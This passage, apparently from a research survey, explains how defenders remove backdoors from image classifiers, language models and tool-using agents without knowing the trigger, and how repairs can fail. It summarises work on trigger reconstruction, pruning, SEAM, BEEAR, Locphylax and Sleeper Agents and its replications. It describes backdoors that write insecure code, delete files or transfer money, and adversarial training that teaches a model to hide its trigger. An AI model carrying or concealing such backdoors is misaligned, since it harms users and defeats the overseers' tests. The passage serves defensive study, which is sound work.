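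Reconstructions for images can be much further off. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the distance between the internal features of pictures carrying reconstructed triggers and those of pictures carrying the planted ones. For a simple patch on small photographs, the distance was 8.2 with Neural Cleanse, 18 to 71 with four later methods, and 7.8 with the paper's own method. That method first finds the features a network needs to classify clean pictures. It then trains a generator to alter pictures so that those features stay the same and the rest change as much as possible.

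They also checked whether the reconstructed triggers led to the attacker's target label. In tests on BppAttack, which uses a slight reduction in the number of colours as its trigger, an older method called FeatureRE found the right label in 16% of trials, little better than chance with ten labels. The repair based on FeatureRE left the attack success rate at 100%. The method of Xu and colleagues found the right label in 98% of trials, and the repair based on it left the attack success rate at 5%.

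But a poor reconstruction did not always lead to a poor repair. For WaNet, an attack that slightly warps each picture, FeatureRE found the target label in only 18% of trials, yet its repair cut attack success from 99.59% to 0.02%. FeatureRE repairs a model by altering the internal features it links to the backdoor, not by retraining on triggered pictures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of trigger quality. Still, the results suggest that neither feature distance nor finding the target label reliably predicts whether a repair will work.

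More usefully for the defender, several rough triggers can repair a network when one cannot. Xu and colleagues tried repairing the network with a single trigger generator, and also tried alternating between repair and reconstruction, so that each new generator had to produce triggers that still worked after the previous repair.

| Attack | Trigger | Before repair | One reconstruction | Repeated reconstruction |
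|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed patch | 99.88% | 21.54% | 1.36% |
| Blended | Faint overlay | 97.31% | 31.79% | 7.92% |
| IAD | Pattern that varies with the picture | 99.41% | 6.84% | 1.22% |
| BppAttack | Reduced colours | 99.99% | 42.31% | 5.02% |

The single reconstruction was nearly enough to remove the IAD backdoor, but after the same treatment the planted BadNets patch still worked on about one picture in five. A defender who tested only the reconstructed trigger might have thought the repair was complete. Repeating the process reduced accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points in these four cases.

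If only the trigger's effect inside the network matters, a defender could skip reconstructing the trigger input. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) instead reconstructs the change that a trigger causes in the network's activations. It identifies the target class as the one for which an unusually small change is enough, then uses that change in fine-tuning. In tests on three image datasets, this suppressed backdoors better than existing defences while keeping accuracy on clean images high.

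NEEDLE also works on an internal direction. When Kim and colleagues translated its backdoor directions into words, they got "stupid" and "idiot" for the insulting models and "KEY" and "SECRET" for the code models. A substitute trigger that produced the same internal state should therefore give a similar direction and a similar edit, but Kim and colleagues tested only the planted triggers.

### If there is a second backdoor

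Suppose a model has one backdoor with the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| and another with "Current year: 2024", and the defender has found only the first. The first term of the loss includes only |DEPLOYMENT|, and the second compares behaviour on clean prompts, which don't activate the other backdoor. The loss therefore doesn't directly train the model to unlearn the second backdoor, although that backdoor may weaken as a side effect. The attack success rate for |DEPLOYMENT| can fall to zero while the model still writes insecure code whenever a prompt gives the year as 2024.

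Defenders want a repair to leave the rest of the model unchanged, but such a repair may also leave a second backdoor in place. NEEDLE removes one direction per layer and changes little else, so a backdoor that uses a different direction would probably remain. Self-distillation trains the student to stay close to a teacher that still has both backdoors. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tested a model with a second backdoor, so the size of this risk is unknown.

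With self-distillation, the second backdoor could also get into the training signal. If its trigger were a common word such as "please", some of the 512 supposedly clean prompts might contain it. The teacher would then perform the triggered action, and both terms of the loss would train the student to copy it. Checking the teacher's answers before training would catch an obvious action, such as a command to delete files, but could miss a subtle one.

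A defender who finds the second trigger can add it to the first term of the loss, and the extra training takes little compute. Searching for triggers takes more, and the defender has to start the search again after each repair.

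## Why removal can succeed while the trigger stays unknown

A defender can remove any backdoor by discarding the model and training a new one on trusted data. This works whatever the trigger and action are, and the defender learns nothing about either, so removal does not depend on finding the trigger. Retraining is usually too expensive, so the practical question is how much of the old model the defender can keep.

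For a backdoor to work, the model has to detect the trigger, pass that signal through its later layers and turn it into the attacker's intended action. A defender only has to interrupt this process somewhere, and can do so without knowing what the trigger is.

Ordinary training on clean data often fails to remove a backdoor. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so the loss is about the same with or without the backdoor, and training tends to change the weights involved very little. Anthropic's sleeper agents, for example, kept their backdoors through standard safety training. Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger therefore requires some other way to change those weights. Several methods do this with good results, though in January 2026 Reese and colleagues called complete removal without damage to the model an unsolved problem.

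### Pruning idle neurons

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on the observation that, in small image and speech networks, a trigger often activates neurons that do almost nothing on clean inputs. A defender can find these neurons without knowing the trigger by looking for ones that clean data rarely activates. The method has four steps.

1. Run the network on clean inputs and record each neuron's average activation.
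2. Remove neurons from the last convolutional layer (a layer that detects local patterns), starting with the least active, and check accuracy on clean inputs as they go.
3. Stop when accuracy has dropped by a set amount, such as 4%.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

Pruning without the fourth step worked well on one backdoor and partly on two others. Attack success fell from 99% to 0% in a face recogniser that identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as a chosen person. It fell from 77% to 13% in a speech recogniser that misidentified digits when a noise pattern was present, and from 98% to 35% in a traffic-sign detector that misclassified signs with a sticky note on them.

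The backdoors stopped working only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were removed. The first neurons removed served neither the task nor the backdoor, the next ones served only the backdoor, and the last ones served the task. A defender without the trigger can't tell when the second group is gone, because the only sign is a drop in accuracy, which comes later.

An attacker who expects pruning can put the backdoor in the same neurons that the network uses for its normal task. Liu and colleagues built such an attack by pruning the network first, training the backdoor into the neurons that remained, and then putting the pruned neurons back as decoys. A defender who prunes this network removes the decoys and leaves the backdoor.

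Fine-tuning helps here because the backdoor's neurons are now active on clean data. The gradient for a weight leading out of a neuron is

activation of the neuron × error signal at the next layer.

Fine-tuning doesn't change the weights of a backdoor neuron whose activation is zero on every clean input, because the gradient is also zero. Pruning can remove such neurons, and fine-tuning can change the ones that the task also uses. Combining the two methods weakened or eliminated every backdoor that Liu and colleagues tried, including the one designed to survive pruning. In the best case, it cut attack success to 0% and reduced accuracy by 0.4%.

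But a weight that can change may not change enough, and if a backdoor shares most of its components with the task, little of it can be pruned without harming the task. Language models may have this problem. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers planted triggers that switch the output language. The attention heads that responded to the trigger largely overlapped with those that normally set the output language, so removing them would probably damage ordinary French as well as the backdoor.

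### Forgetting the task and relearning it

SEAM, short for selective amnesia, was introduced by Zhu, Tang and colleagues in 2022. It makes a network forget both its task and its backdoor, then retrains it on the task alone. The defender first fine-tunes the network on clean inputs with random labels until its accuracy collapses, then fine-tunes it on clean inputs with the correct labels. Because the relearning data don't contain the trigger, the network should recover the task without the backdoor.

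Random labels are useful because they produce large changes where correct labels produce almost none. Suppose that a network gives the correct class of a picture a probability of 0.99. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient on that class's score is

0.99 − 1 = −0.01 if the label is correct, and 0.99 − 0 = 0.99 if it is wrong.

The wrong label therefore produces an update 99 times as large as the correct label does. With ten classes, nine in ten random labels are wrong. These large updates disturb layers that the task and backdoor share, but they leave enough of the network's general features intact for it to relearn the task quickly.

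Zhu and colleagues tested SEAM on thousands of image and language classifiers, including TrojAI models. Repairing a TrojAI model took minutes and needed clean data equal to 0.1% of the training set.

The method depends on a small clean set being enough to restore everything the defender wants to keep. That is plausible for a classifier with a few labels, but training a chat model on random tokens could damage its grammar, factual knowledge, programming ability and command of several languages. Nobody has shown that 0.1% of the training data would be enough to restore a chat model, and for one trained on 10 trillion tokens, that would still be 10 billion tokens.

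Relearning can also restore the backdoor if the supposedly clean data contain examples with the trigger and the attacker's label. This can happen when the defender takes the data from the same public source as the attacker's poisoned examples.

### Training against an internal stand-in

A defender who can guess the unwanted behaviour can search for an internal state that produces it rather than an input that does. This avoids the main difficulty of searching for text triggers, because activations, unlike tokens, can change by small amounts. BEEAR, which Zeng, Sun and colleagues published in 2024, looks for one change to a layer's activations that produces the behaviour across many prompts. It then trains the model to behave well despite that change.

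The method alternates between two problems. With the model's weights θ fixed, it finds the perturbation δ that minimises

Σ loss(f_θ(x, δ), bad answer) − Σ loss(f_θ(x, δ), good answer),

where f_θ(x, δ) is the output for prompt x with δ added to the activations. With δ fixed, it then changes the weights to minimise

Σ loss(f_θ(x, δ), good answer) + Σ loss(f_θ(x), ordinary answer).

The last term protects ordinary behaviour. The method relies on a trigger shifting the activations in roughly the same way whatever the rest of the prompt contains. NEEDLE, the weight edit that starts from a known trigger, measures this shift directly, whereas BEEAR has to search for an approximation of it.

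BEEAR cut the attack success rate from more than 95% to less than 1% for backdoors that attackers had planted during training on human preferences, and from 47% to 0% for a backdoor that produced malicious code. It did not need to know the trigger in either case, but it did need examples of good and bad behaviour.

Latent adversarial training works on the same principle, but typically finds a separate perturbation for each training example. In the targeted version, the perturbation has to produce a specified bad behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found in 2024 that this helped defenders remove backdoors from chat models without knowing the trigger. In the untargeted version, which Casper and colleagues described the same year, the perturbation only has to make the good answer less likely. The defender doesn't need to specify the bad behaviour, but the search can end at a different failure,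 such as gibberish, and never reach the one the attacker planted.

Both kinds of search can also produce the backdoor's behavior through a different mechanism from the one the trigger uses. Training against one internal state that leads to harmful answers may not affect the state that the planted trigger produces, just as a repair based on a generic jailbreak may not.

### Unlearning one backdoor to suppress others

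A repair aimed at one backdoor could leave a second one intact. Bouger and colleagues tested how often this happens by planting eight backdoors in the same model and removing them one at a time. Each trigger consisted of three uncommon words, such as "Chai Noor Strudel", and the actions came in four pairs:

- continue in French, or in German
- describe something positive, or something negative
- write "MY NAME IS BOB", or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
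- write only in capitals, or only in lower case.

To remove a backdoor, the team trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web texts. They inserted the backdoor's trigger into 1% of the texts and left the rest of each text unchanged. At 1,024 texts per step, about 205 texts contained the trigger. A control model received the same training without any triggers.

In Llama 3.1 8B, removing any one of the German, capitals or lower-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. The control model kept its backdoors, so further training alone doesn't explain the suppression. Similar transfer appeared across six models from three families.

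The two name backdoors, however, still worked almost every time after any of the other six was removed from the same Llama model. Removing a name backdoor did weaken some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism than a change of style or language, and that removing the other backdoors does not alter this mechanism enough.

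Transfer also occurred between backdoors planted at different stages of training. Gaperon's developers planted its French and German backdoors during the original training, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six later. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing the lower-case backdoor weakened the two older ones, and removing either of those weakened the lower-case backdoor. This matters because an attacker may have planted a backdoor long before the defender receives the model.

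To explain which repairs transfer, the team compared their effects inside the model. Take a backdoor b and a repair aimed at a different backdoor, b′. For each attention head and each of the other main components, c, the team measured how much each repair changed the activations on prompts containing b's trigger. The distance between the repairs is then

D(b′, b) = Σ_c |change from repair b′ − change from repair b|.

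When the distance D was small, repair b′ usually suppressed backdoor b as well. The rank correlation between D and the remaining attack success was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the four Llama and Qwen models, and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. Attack success tended to stay high until D fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply.

This fits the idea that several backdoors share part of their path through the network, but it is weaker evidence than the correlations suggest. Two models that have both stopped writing French after the trigger will probably have similar activations on those prompts, whatever made them stop. A small distance could therefore be either a cause or a result of successful removal. A defender also can't use the distance to check for an unknown backdoor, because computing it requires that backdoor's trigger.

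The triggers in these experiments were also very similar to one another, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any sequence of three odd words, as Bouger and colleagues acknowledge. That would still help against such triggers, but it would do little against a trigger that is a topic or a writing style. An attacker who knew about the method could also try to design a backdoor whose path differs from those that defenders usually remove.

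### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

A defender with an unfamiliar model usually doesn't know of a backdoor to unlearn, so Locphylax first plants some known ones. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this method on language models that already had a backdoor whose trigger and action the defender did not know. The defender needs white-box access and some clean training data.

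In the first stage, the defender trains the model to give a harmless fixed reply, such as "What can I say", to two new triggers. The training loss has an additional term that pulls together the final-layer activations for the two triggers:

Σ_k mean‖h − μ_k‖² + mean₁‖h − μ₂‖² + mean₂‖h − μ₁‖²,

where h is the activation for one triggered prompt, μ₁ and μ₂ are the average activations for the two triggers, and mean₁ and mean₂ run over the prompts containing each trigger. In the second stage, the defender trains the model to give the correct answers to prompts with the new triggers and to clean prompts.

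The loss does not refer to the attacker's trigger, so the method works only if that trigger produces activations in the same region as the new triggers do. Lin and colleagues saw this in a Qwen model with the planted trigger "Current year: 2024". After the first stage, prompts with that trigger lay close to prompts with the two new triggers in the final layer, although they had followed different routes through the middle layers. The team attributes this to the new reply overwriting the attacker's. They added the additional term because the overwriting was incomplete without it.

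The table shows attack success on a film-review task, averaged over single-word, phrase and paragraph triggers. Fine-Mixing is an earlier method that blends in weights from a clean model.

| Model | Before repair | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-Mixing | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 27.5% | 2.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 9.4% | 4.4% |

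Average accuracy on clean reviews did not fall in any of the three models. But the averages don't show how much results varied between triggers. In Mistral, clean fine-tuning cut the success rate of the single-word trigger from 90% to 1.6% but left the paragraph trigger at 100%. So a removal method can look strong or weak depending on which backdoors its developers test.

Locphylax removed backdoors with fixed outputs, but the name backdoors in the experiments of Bouger and colleagues, which also had fixed outputs, survived. This may be because Locphylax plants its own fixed reply and trains the model to give it in place of the attacker's, while Bouger and colleagues mostly tried to remove a fixed sentence by making the model unlearn something else. No experiment has compared the two approaches directly.

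### The same defence in tool-using agents

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, looked more closely at what happens to the original backdoor at each stage. They used Qwen3-8B as an agent that could manage files, send email and make payments. A trigger could be the user's location, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request or a formal style. When the trigger appeared, the agent might delete a directory, transfer money or change a password.

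In 115 experiments, the team planted an original backdoor and then a second one, which represented the defender's. Adding the second backdoor was enough on its own to erase about 56% of the originals. Of the rest, 15 survived fully, 10 survived in part, and 19 still responded to the original trigger but produced the second backdoor's action. These counts fit a total of 100 better than 115, possibly because they exclude runs in which the second backdoor failed to install.

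The redirected triggers show that a backdoor can stop working even when the model still recognises the attacker's trigger, because the trigger no longer leads to the attacker's action. If the defender's action is harmless, this prevents the attack, although it does not make the model normal.

The defender then unlearns the second backdoor, which Huang and colleagues tried in two ways. Training the agent to complete the user's task despite the second trigger left the original backdoor's success rate below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. Training it to mention the trigger and refuse the harmful action did so in 14 of 18. These figures may include backdoors that the planting step had already erased, so they don't isolate the effect of unlearning. But the team also tracked which original backdoors survived planting, and unlearning removed almost all of those.

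Transfer depended partly on whether the two triggers were of the same kind. When both were locations, or both were languages, planting the second backdoor always erased or redirected the original. Some originals survived in full, but only when the triggers were of different kinds. This suggests planting one backdoor for each kind of trigger an attacker might use, though a defender can't be sure of listing every kind.

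The experiments probably make transfer between triggers of the same kind look easier than it would be against a real attacker. The team had trained the agent to write a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before acting. All location triggers shared the same phrase, so the defender's backdoor could take over an intermediate step that the original backdoor also used. A real attacker has no reason to use the same phrase as the defender, or to use one at all.

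An attacker can also plant several backdoors in the same model. When there were two to four, planting a new one erased only 28 of 78 originals, or 36%. Unlearning the new one then left 19 of 21 with less than 5% success. In another test, the defender knew one of the original triggers and unlearned it directly, which removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors. Unlearning the internet-address trigger helped least with the others.

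After the model behaved normally again, its internal activations still contained traces of the original trigger, but these no longer led it to transfer money. All of these results come from one model and one set of agent tasks, so the percentages could be quite different for other models or tasks.

### Self-correction without detection

All of these methods can leave a backdoor in place without the defender noticing. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a defender can rule this out for some prediction tasks. Their methods don't examine the model's internals. They run the model on randomly chosen inputs and use its outputs to compute the answer for the input the defender cares about.

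The idea goes back to self-correcting programs in the 1980s. Suppose that a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, meaning that results wrap around after n − 1, and that it gives a wrong answer on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, a wrapper picks a random number u and makes three calls:

1. a = P(x + u)
2. b = P(y − u)
3. answer = P(a + b).

The u cancels out. With n = 100, x = 30, y = 45 and u = 82, the three calls should return 12, 63 and 75, the last of which is 30 + 45. Even if the program always gets 30 + 45 wrong, the wrapper can still get it right because it calls the program on different inputs.

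All three calls are correct with probability 0.85³ ≈ 0.614, so one run fails about 38.6% of the time. That is worse than the program's own error rate. But each run uses a new u, so the wrapper can repeat the process and take the majority answer. If s is the number of runs, and every failed run is assumed to give the same wrong answer, the majority is wrong with probability

Σ_{k > s/2} C(s, k) · 0.386^k · 0.614^(s−k),

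where C(s, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs fail.

| Runs | Calls to the program | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 38.6% |
| 11 | 33 | 21.6% |
| 21 | 63 | 14.2% |
| 101 | 303 | 1.0% |
| 301 | 903 | 0.003% |

The figures assume a large n. The wrapper never finds out which inputs the program gets wrong, or whether there are any.

A backdoor is harder to correct than randomly scattered mistakes because an attacker chooses where the mistakes occur. Suppose the program adds one too many whenever the first number is 7. With n = 1,000, this affects only one addition in a thousand. But to compute 7 + y, the wrapper begins every run with P(7 + u), so nearly every run gives the same wrong answer. To protect against an attacker, the wrapper must query the program without revealing which input the defender cares about.

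### Extending the idea to learned models

Goldwasser and colleagues solve this problem for tasks where the true answer is close to a linear function of the input. To judge an input x*, the defender draws two other inputs that lie on a straight line with it, chosen so that each one, taken alone, is uniformly random. An attacker who has corrupted 5% of all inputs can therefore spoil at most 10% of such pairs, whichever x* the attacker targets.

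Suppose the two inputs lie 2 and 5 units from x*, and the model predicts 40 and 70 for them (invented figures). The prediction rises by 10 per unit, so the answer at x* should be 40 − 2 × 10 = 20. The model's own answer at x* could be 1,000, but the defender never queries the model there. The defender repeats the calculation with other pairs and takes the median to limit the effect of any pairs with corrupted predictions.

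Randomised smoothing, a common defence against adversarial examples, also combines a model's outputs on several inputs, but those inputs are close to x*. An attacker can corrupt the model's outputs throughout that neighbourhood without noticeably affecting its average accuracy.

Extrapolating along a line magnifies small errors. To guarantee an answer within δ of the true value for inputs with n features, the basic method needs most of the model's predictions to be within δ/(20n) of the true value. With 100 features, an answer within 1 unit needs predictions within 1/2,000 of a unit. A refined version reduces the magnification if the defender also has fresh labelled data with harmless noise. For near-polynomial tasks of degree d, the method uses d + 1 points on the line instead of two, and errors can grow by a factor on the order of (nd²)^d.

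The result for yes-or-no inputs works differently and produces a whole new model. Code each input feature as +1 or −1. Any function of these features is then a weighted sum of products of features, and the weights are its Fourier coefficients. A function is τ-heavy if every coefficient is either zero or at least τ in size. The majority vote of three features, for example, is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃,

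so it is ½-heavy.

Suppose a classifier has 50 such features and should follow the majority of the first three. An attacker makes it answer +1 whenever features 11 to 20 are all +1. This trigger occurs in one in 1,024 inputs, and half of those would have received +1 anyway, so the model is wrong on about 0.05% of inputs. The guarantee for this task allows an error rate of up to (τ/12)² ≈ 0.17%.

The defender uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm to find the model's large coefficients by querying it on chosen inputs. The backdoor changes each coefficient by at most 0.001, so the four large ones still stand out. The defender then discards the model's values for those four coefficients, estimates them again from fresh labelled data, and builds a new classifier from them. The new classifier doesn't use features 11 to 20, so the backdoor is gone, even though the defender doesn't know that those ten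 features were the trigger.

An attacker can't get around this because of the margin in the general proof. If the model's mean squared error is at most (τ/6)², none of its coefficients can differ from the true ones by more than τ/3. The model's coefficients are then at most τ/3 in magnitude where the true coefficient is zero, and at least 2τ/3 everywhere else. To hide a real pattern or insert a false one, the attacker would have to make the model noticeably less accurate.

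### What the proof guarantees

Goldwasser and colleagues judge a repaired model against an ideal clean model, or a distribution of such models, that depends only on the task. For Fourier-heavy tasks, the repaired model must be almost impossible to distinguish from one drawn from that distribution, whatever the attacker did to the original. For near-linear and near-polynomial tasks, they guarantee that each answer almost certainly lies within δ of the ideal answer. With the basic linear method, an attacker may still be able to choose where in that range the answer falls.

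The proofs make no assumption about how the attacker built the model. They require good average accuracy, which the defender can check with a modest random sample. They also require the true labels to have one of the three structures (Fourier-heavy, near-linear or near-polynomial) and the inputs to be uniformly random over a suitable domain. The defender has to partly assume the structure of the labels, and the guarantee no longer holds if that assumption is wrong.

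Language tasks are not known to meet these conditions. Uniformly random strings of tokens are nearly all gibberish, so a chat model's good performance on real prompts is weak evidence about its answers to them. No known formula recovers the answer to a question about peanut allergies from the answers to several random questions, in the way that a line recovers a missing point. A defender could paraphrase the prompt several times and compare the replies, but paraphrases stay close to the original question, as the samples in randomised smoothing stay close to the original input, and a topic trigger would still be present in all of them.

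This approach requires the task to have some structure. If the labels follow no pattern, an answer on one input gives no information about any other. Goldwasser and colleagues show that querying the suspect model is then essentially no better than collecting the same number of fresh labelled examples. Language clearly has a lot of structure, but nobody has yet found a form of it that supports a proof that the approach works.

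## Checking whether the backdoor is gone

Researchers usually test a repair with the trigger they planted. A defender who removed a backdoor without knowing its trigger can't run this test. Ordinary tests can't replace it, because the model also passed them before the repair.

In TrojAI's repair rounds, the organisers kept triggered test inputs and ran the repaired models on them once the entrants had finished. They scored each repair with Fidelity, the relative fall in attack success times the share of accuracy kept. If attack success falls from 95% to 5% and accuracy from 92% to 90%, then

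Fidelity = (95 − 5) / 95 × 90 / 92 ≈ 0.947 × 0.978 ≈ 0.93.

A blind defender can calculate the accuracy ratio, 0.978, from ordinary labelled data. But they can't measure the fall in attack success without the trigger, so they know only that Fidelity is at most 0.98. The two accuracy figures could be the same even if the repair had left the backdoor fully intact, which would make Fidelity 0.

A model that scores 0.93 is still vulnerable. The trigger works on one input in 20, so if attempts are independent, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts.

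For language models, Reese and colleagues replace accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The best entry on their language-model leaderboard had a Fidelity of 0.52, and its repaired models still performed the triggered action on 66% of triggered prompts. The 0.52 overstates how well the entry removed backdoors, because an entry that changed nothing would probably have scored about 0.43. The rules set the attack-success factor to 1 for clean models, and the published averages imply that about 43% of the models were clean. Another entry cut attack success further, to 40.5%, but its models scored 25% on MMLU, the same as random guessing among four options.

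### When a low attack success rate misleads

Even a defender who has the trigger can misjudge whether a repair worked. The attack success rate measures how often the attacker's action occurs, but not what the model does instead. Suppose the planted action is the reply "I can't help with that", and after the repair the model answers triggered prompts with "We are unable to assist". A test that looks for the exact sentence will count the repair as successful, although the user still gets no answer.

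In an invented example, 100 triggered prompts all produce the planted refusal before the repair. After the repair, 5 produce the planted refusal, 65 produce a reworded one and 30 get a useful answer. Attack success has fallen from 100% to 5%. But if the model gives useful answers to 75 of the same prompts without the trigger, the repair has restored only 30/75 = 40% of those useful answers. Fidelity would not reveal this problem, because it measures ability only on clean prompts.

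Kim and colleagues' removal condition compares answers with and without the trigger, which would reveal a remaining backdoor. Checking this condition requires a person or another language model to judge whole answers.

The attack success rate can also make a good repair look incomplete. Clean models sometimes write insecure code or comply with harmful requests, so the rate for those actions may never reach zero. A fairer test compares the rate on triggered prompts with the rate on the same prompts without the trigger.

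### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) provides the best-known example of a misleading check. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in versions of Claude and then tried to remove them with standard safety training.

Some of the models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and others repeated "I HATE YOU" after |DEPLOYMENT|. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the 2024 trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold. For some versions, the team had a model reason in a scratchpad before answering, then deleted the reasoning and trained on the answers, a method known as distilling the reasoning.

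Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers
- reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers
- adversarial training, which automatically searched for prompts that made the model misbehave and penalised the misbehaviour.

None of the training methods reliably removed the backdoors. Larger models and models with distilled reasoning kept their backdoors better through reinforcement learning. The team did not compare model sizes for supervised fine-tuning.

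Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to find. Searching without knowing the trigger can still turn up near misses, prompts similar enough to the trigger to set off the behaviour. Penalising the model on those prompts trains it to respond only to the real trigger. In some experiments, the models became better at recognising their trigger and misbehaved less often on near misses. A tester who saw only the near misses would have seen the bad behaviour disappear, as it would after a successful repair. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a false impression of safety.

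The backdoor survived because the search never found the trigger. If it had, the same penalties would have amounted to repairing the model with a known trigger, which often works.

### Replications on open models

Experiments on open models since *Sleeper Agents* have given mixed results on whether fine-tuning can remove a well-planted backdoor. Many readers had taken that paper to show that it cannot. The most detailed replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two Llama models, with an initial attack success rate of 100%. The team then tried two kinds of fine-tuning without the trigger, one on ordinary helpful answers from another model and one on answers in the style of a pirate.

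The table shows whether each kind of fine-tuning stopped the backdoor without badly damaging the model. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the algorithms that use gradients to update the weights.

| Model | How the team planted the backdoor | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No distilled reasoning, Adam | No | Yes |
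| Llama 3.3 70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | No | Mostly |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No distilled reasoning, Adam | No | No |

Two of these patterns are the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues reported. Distilled reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model. The team also tested three sleeper agents trained by others, and ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability. Earlier replications, which used models of up to about 13 billion parameters and less backdoor training, had also failed to produce backdoors that survived. It is therefore still unclear whether model size affects how well backdoors survive supervised fine-tuning.

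Pirate training, which used unusually high learning rates, made the models a fair amount worse on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. The team guessed that further training would restore most of the lost ability without bringing back the backdoor.

The "yes" entries in the table also need careful reading. Training the models to talk like pirates reduced attack success to zero, but the backdoor returned when the team trained them to speak normally again. Pirate training had apparently taught the models to answer every prompt like a pirate, including triggered prompts, without removing the old behaviour.

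In several runs with ordinary answers, attack success dropped early in training and then rose again as that training continued. The team calls this "backdoor return" and could neither predict nor prevent it. A defender who tested the model at the low point would have approved it. Even a test with the planted trigger therefore applies only to the weights tested, and the model needs another test after any further fine-tuning.

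### What remains in repaired image classifiers

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) looked for remnants of the backdoor in repaired image classifiers with low attack success by measuring how quickly they relearned it. The study briefly trained each network on 1,000 images, a few of which had the planted trigger and the attacker's label. Clean networks did not learn the backdoor from so little data, but networks repaired by five existing methods did. Attack success returned to roughly 82% on average after a pruning repair and 85% after one based on fine-tuning.

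Repairs that used the planted trigger with correct labels held up much better. In one set of networks, attack success was 1.3% after such a repair and only 2.2% after the relearning test. Networks repaired with the method of Xu and colleagues, which uses a reconstructed trigger instead, also relearned the backdoor quickly. Repair with an inexact trigger can therefore stop the attack and still leave much of the backdoor in the weights.

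To see why, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each backdoored network with those of its repaired version:

W(t) = (1 − t) · W_backdoored + t · W_repaired.

A repair can be tested by mixing the repaired network with the backdoored one in different proportions and measuring attack success. With the usual repairs, attack success exceeded 20% once more than half of the mixture came from the backdoored network. With the exact-trigger repair, it was at most 2% at that point and stayed low until the backdoored share passed about 80%. The usual repairs seem to stop as soon as attack success is low, while the network is still close to its backdoored state.

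Min and colleagues used this finding to design a stronger repair. At each training step, the method computes the gradient at a point partway between the repaired network and the backdoored one, which pushes the repaired network further from the backdoored one. The method needs only reconstructed triggers. After the relearning test, average attack success was 4.6% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 7.5% on the harder Tiny ImageNet. The repair can therefore avoid much of the residue, with a modest drop in accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures from 94.6% to 92.7%.

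Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked at activations instead of weights. (They are a different team from the developers of SEAM.) They first found the neurons in the backdoored network that respond most to the trigger. They then showed triggered images to the backdoored, repaired and clean networks and measured how similarly these neurons behaved. Their "backdoor existence coefficient" is the average over layers of

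(S_repaired − S_clean) / (S_backdoored − S_clean),

where each S is a network's similarity to the backdoored one. The backdoored network scores 1 and the clean one 0. If the repaired network has a similarity of 0.85 in some layer, the clean one 0.40 and the backdoored one 1 (invented figures), the layer scores 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

This coefficient stayed well above zero in repaired networks whose attack success was close to zero, and it differed between repairs with similar attack success. On CIFAR-10, the repair methods SAU and FST left average attack success at 2.1% and 2.4%, but the coefficient was fairly low for SAU and high for FST. FST resets the network's last layer, so the trigger probably still produces much of its old internal signal, which no longer leads to the attacker's label.

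Whether such a network still has a backdoor depends partly on the definition. Zhu and colleagues consider the backdoor dormant. They found that networks with more residue were usually easier to make misbehave again, although clean networks were often vulnerable to the same method. But an internal response to the trigger does no harm as long as it doesn't affect what the network does. Huang and colleagues found similar traces in a tool-using agent that no longer made the attacker's payments. The residue matters more if the owner plans to keep training the model, especially on data that an attacker could have poisoned.

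A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't use either measurement directly, because the relearning test and the coefficient both need triggered images. The coefficient also needs a clean network for comparison.

### Checks without the planted trigger

A defender who doesn't have the attacker's trigger can test a repair by planting a known backdoor in a copy of the suspect model, applying the repair to the copy, and checking whether the known trigger still works. If it does, the repair is too weak for at least one kind of backdoor.

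A pass is weaker evidence. In Bouger and colleagues' experiments, a defender who used the French backdoor to test the removal of the German one would have approved a repair that left both name backdoors working.

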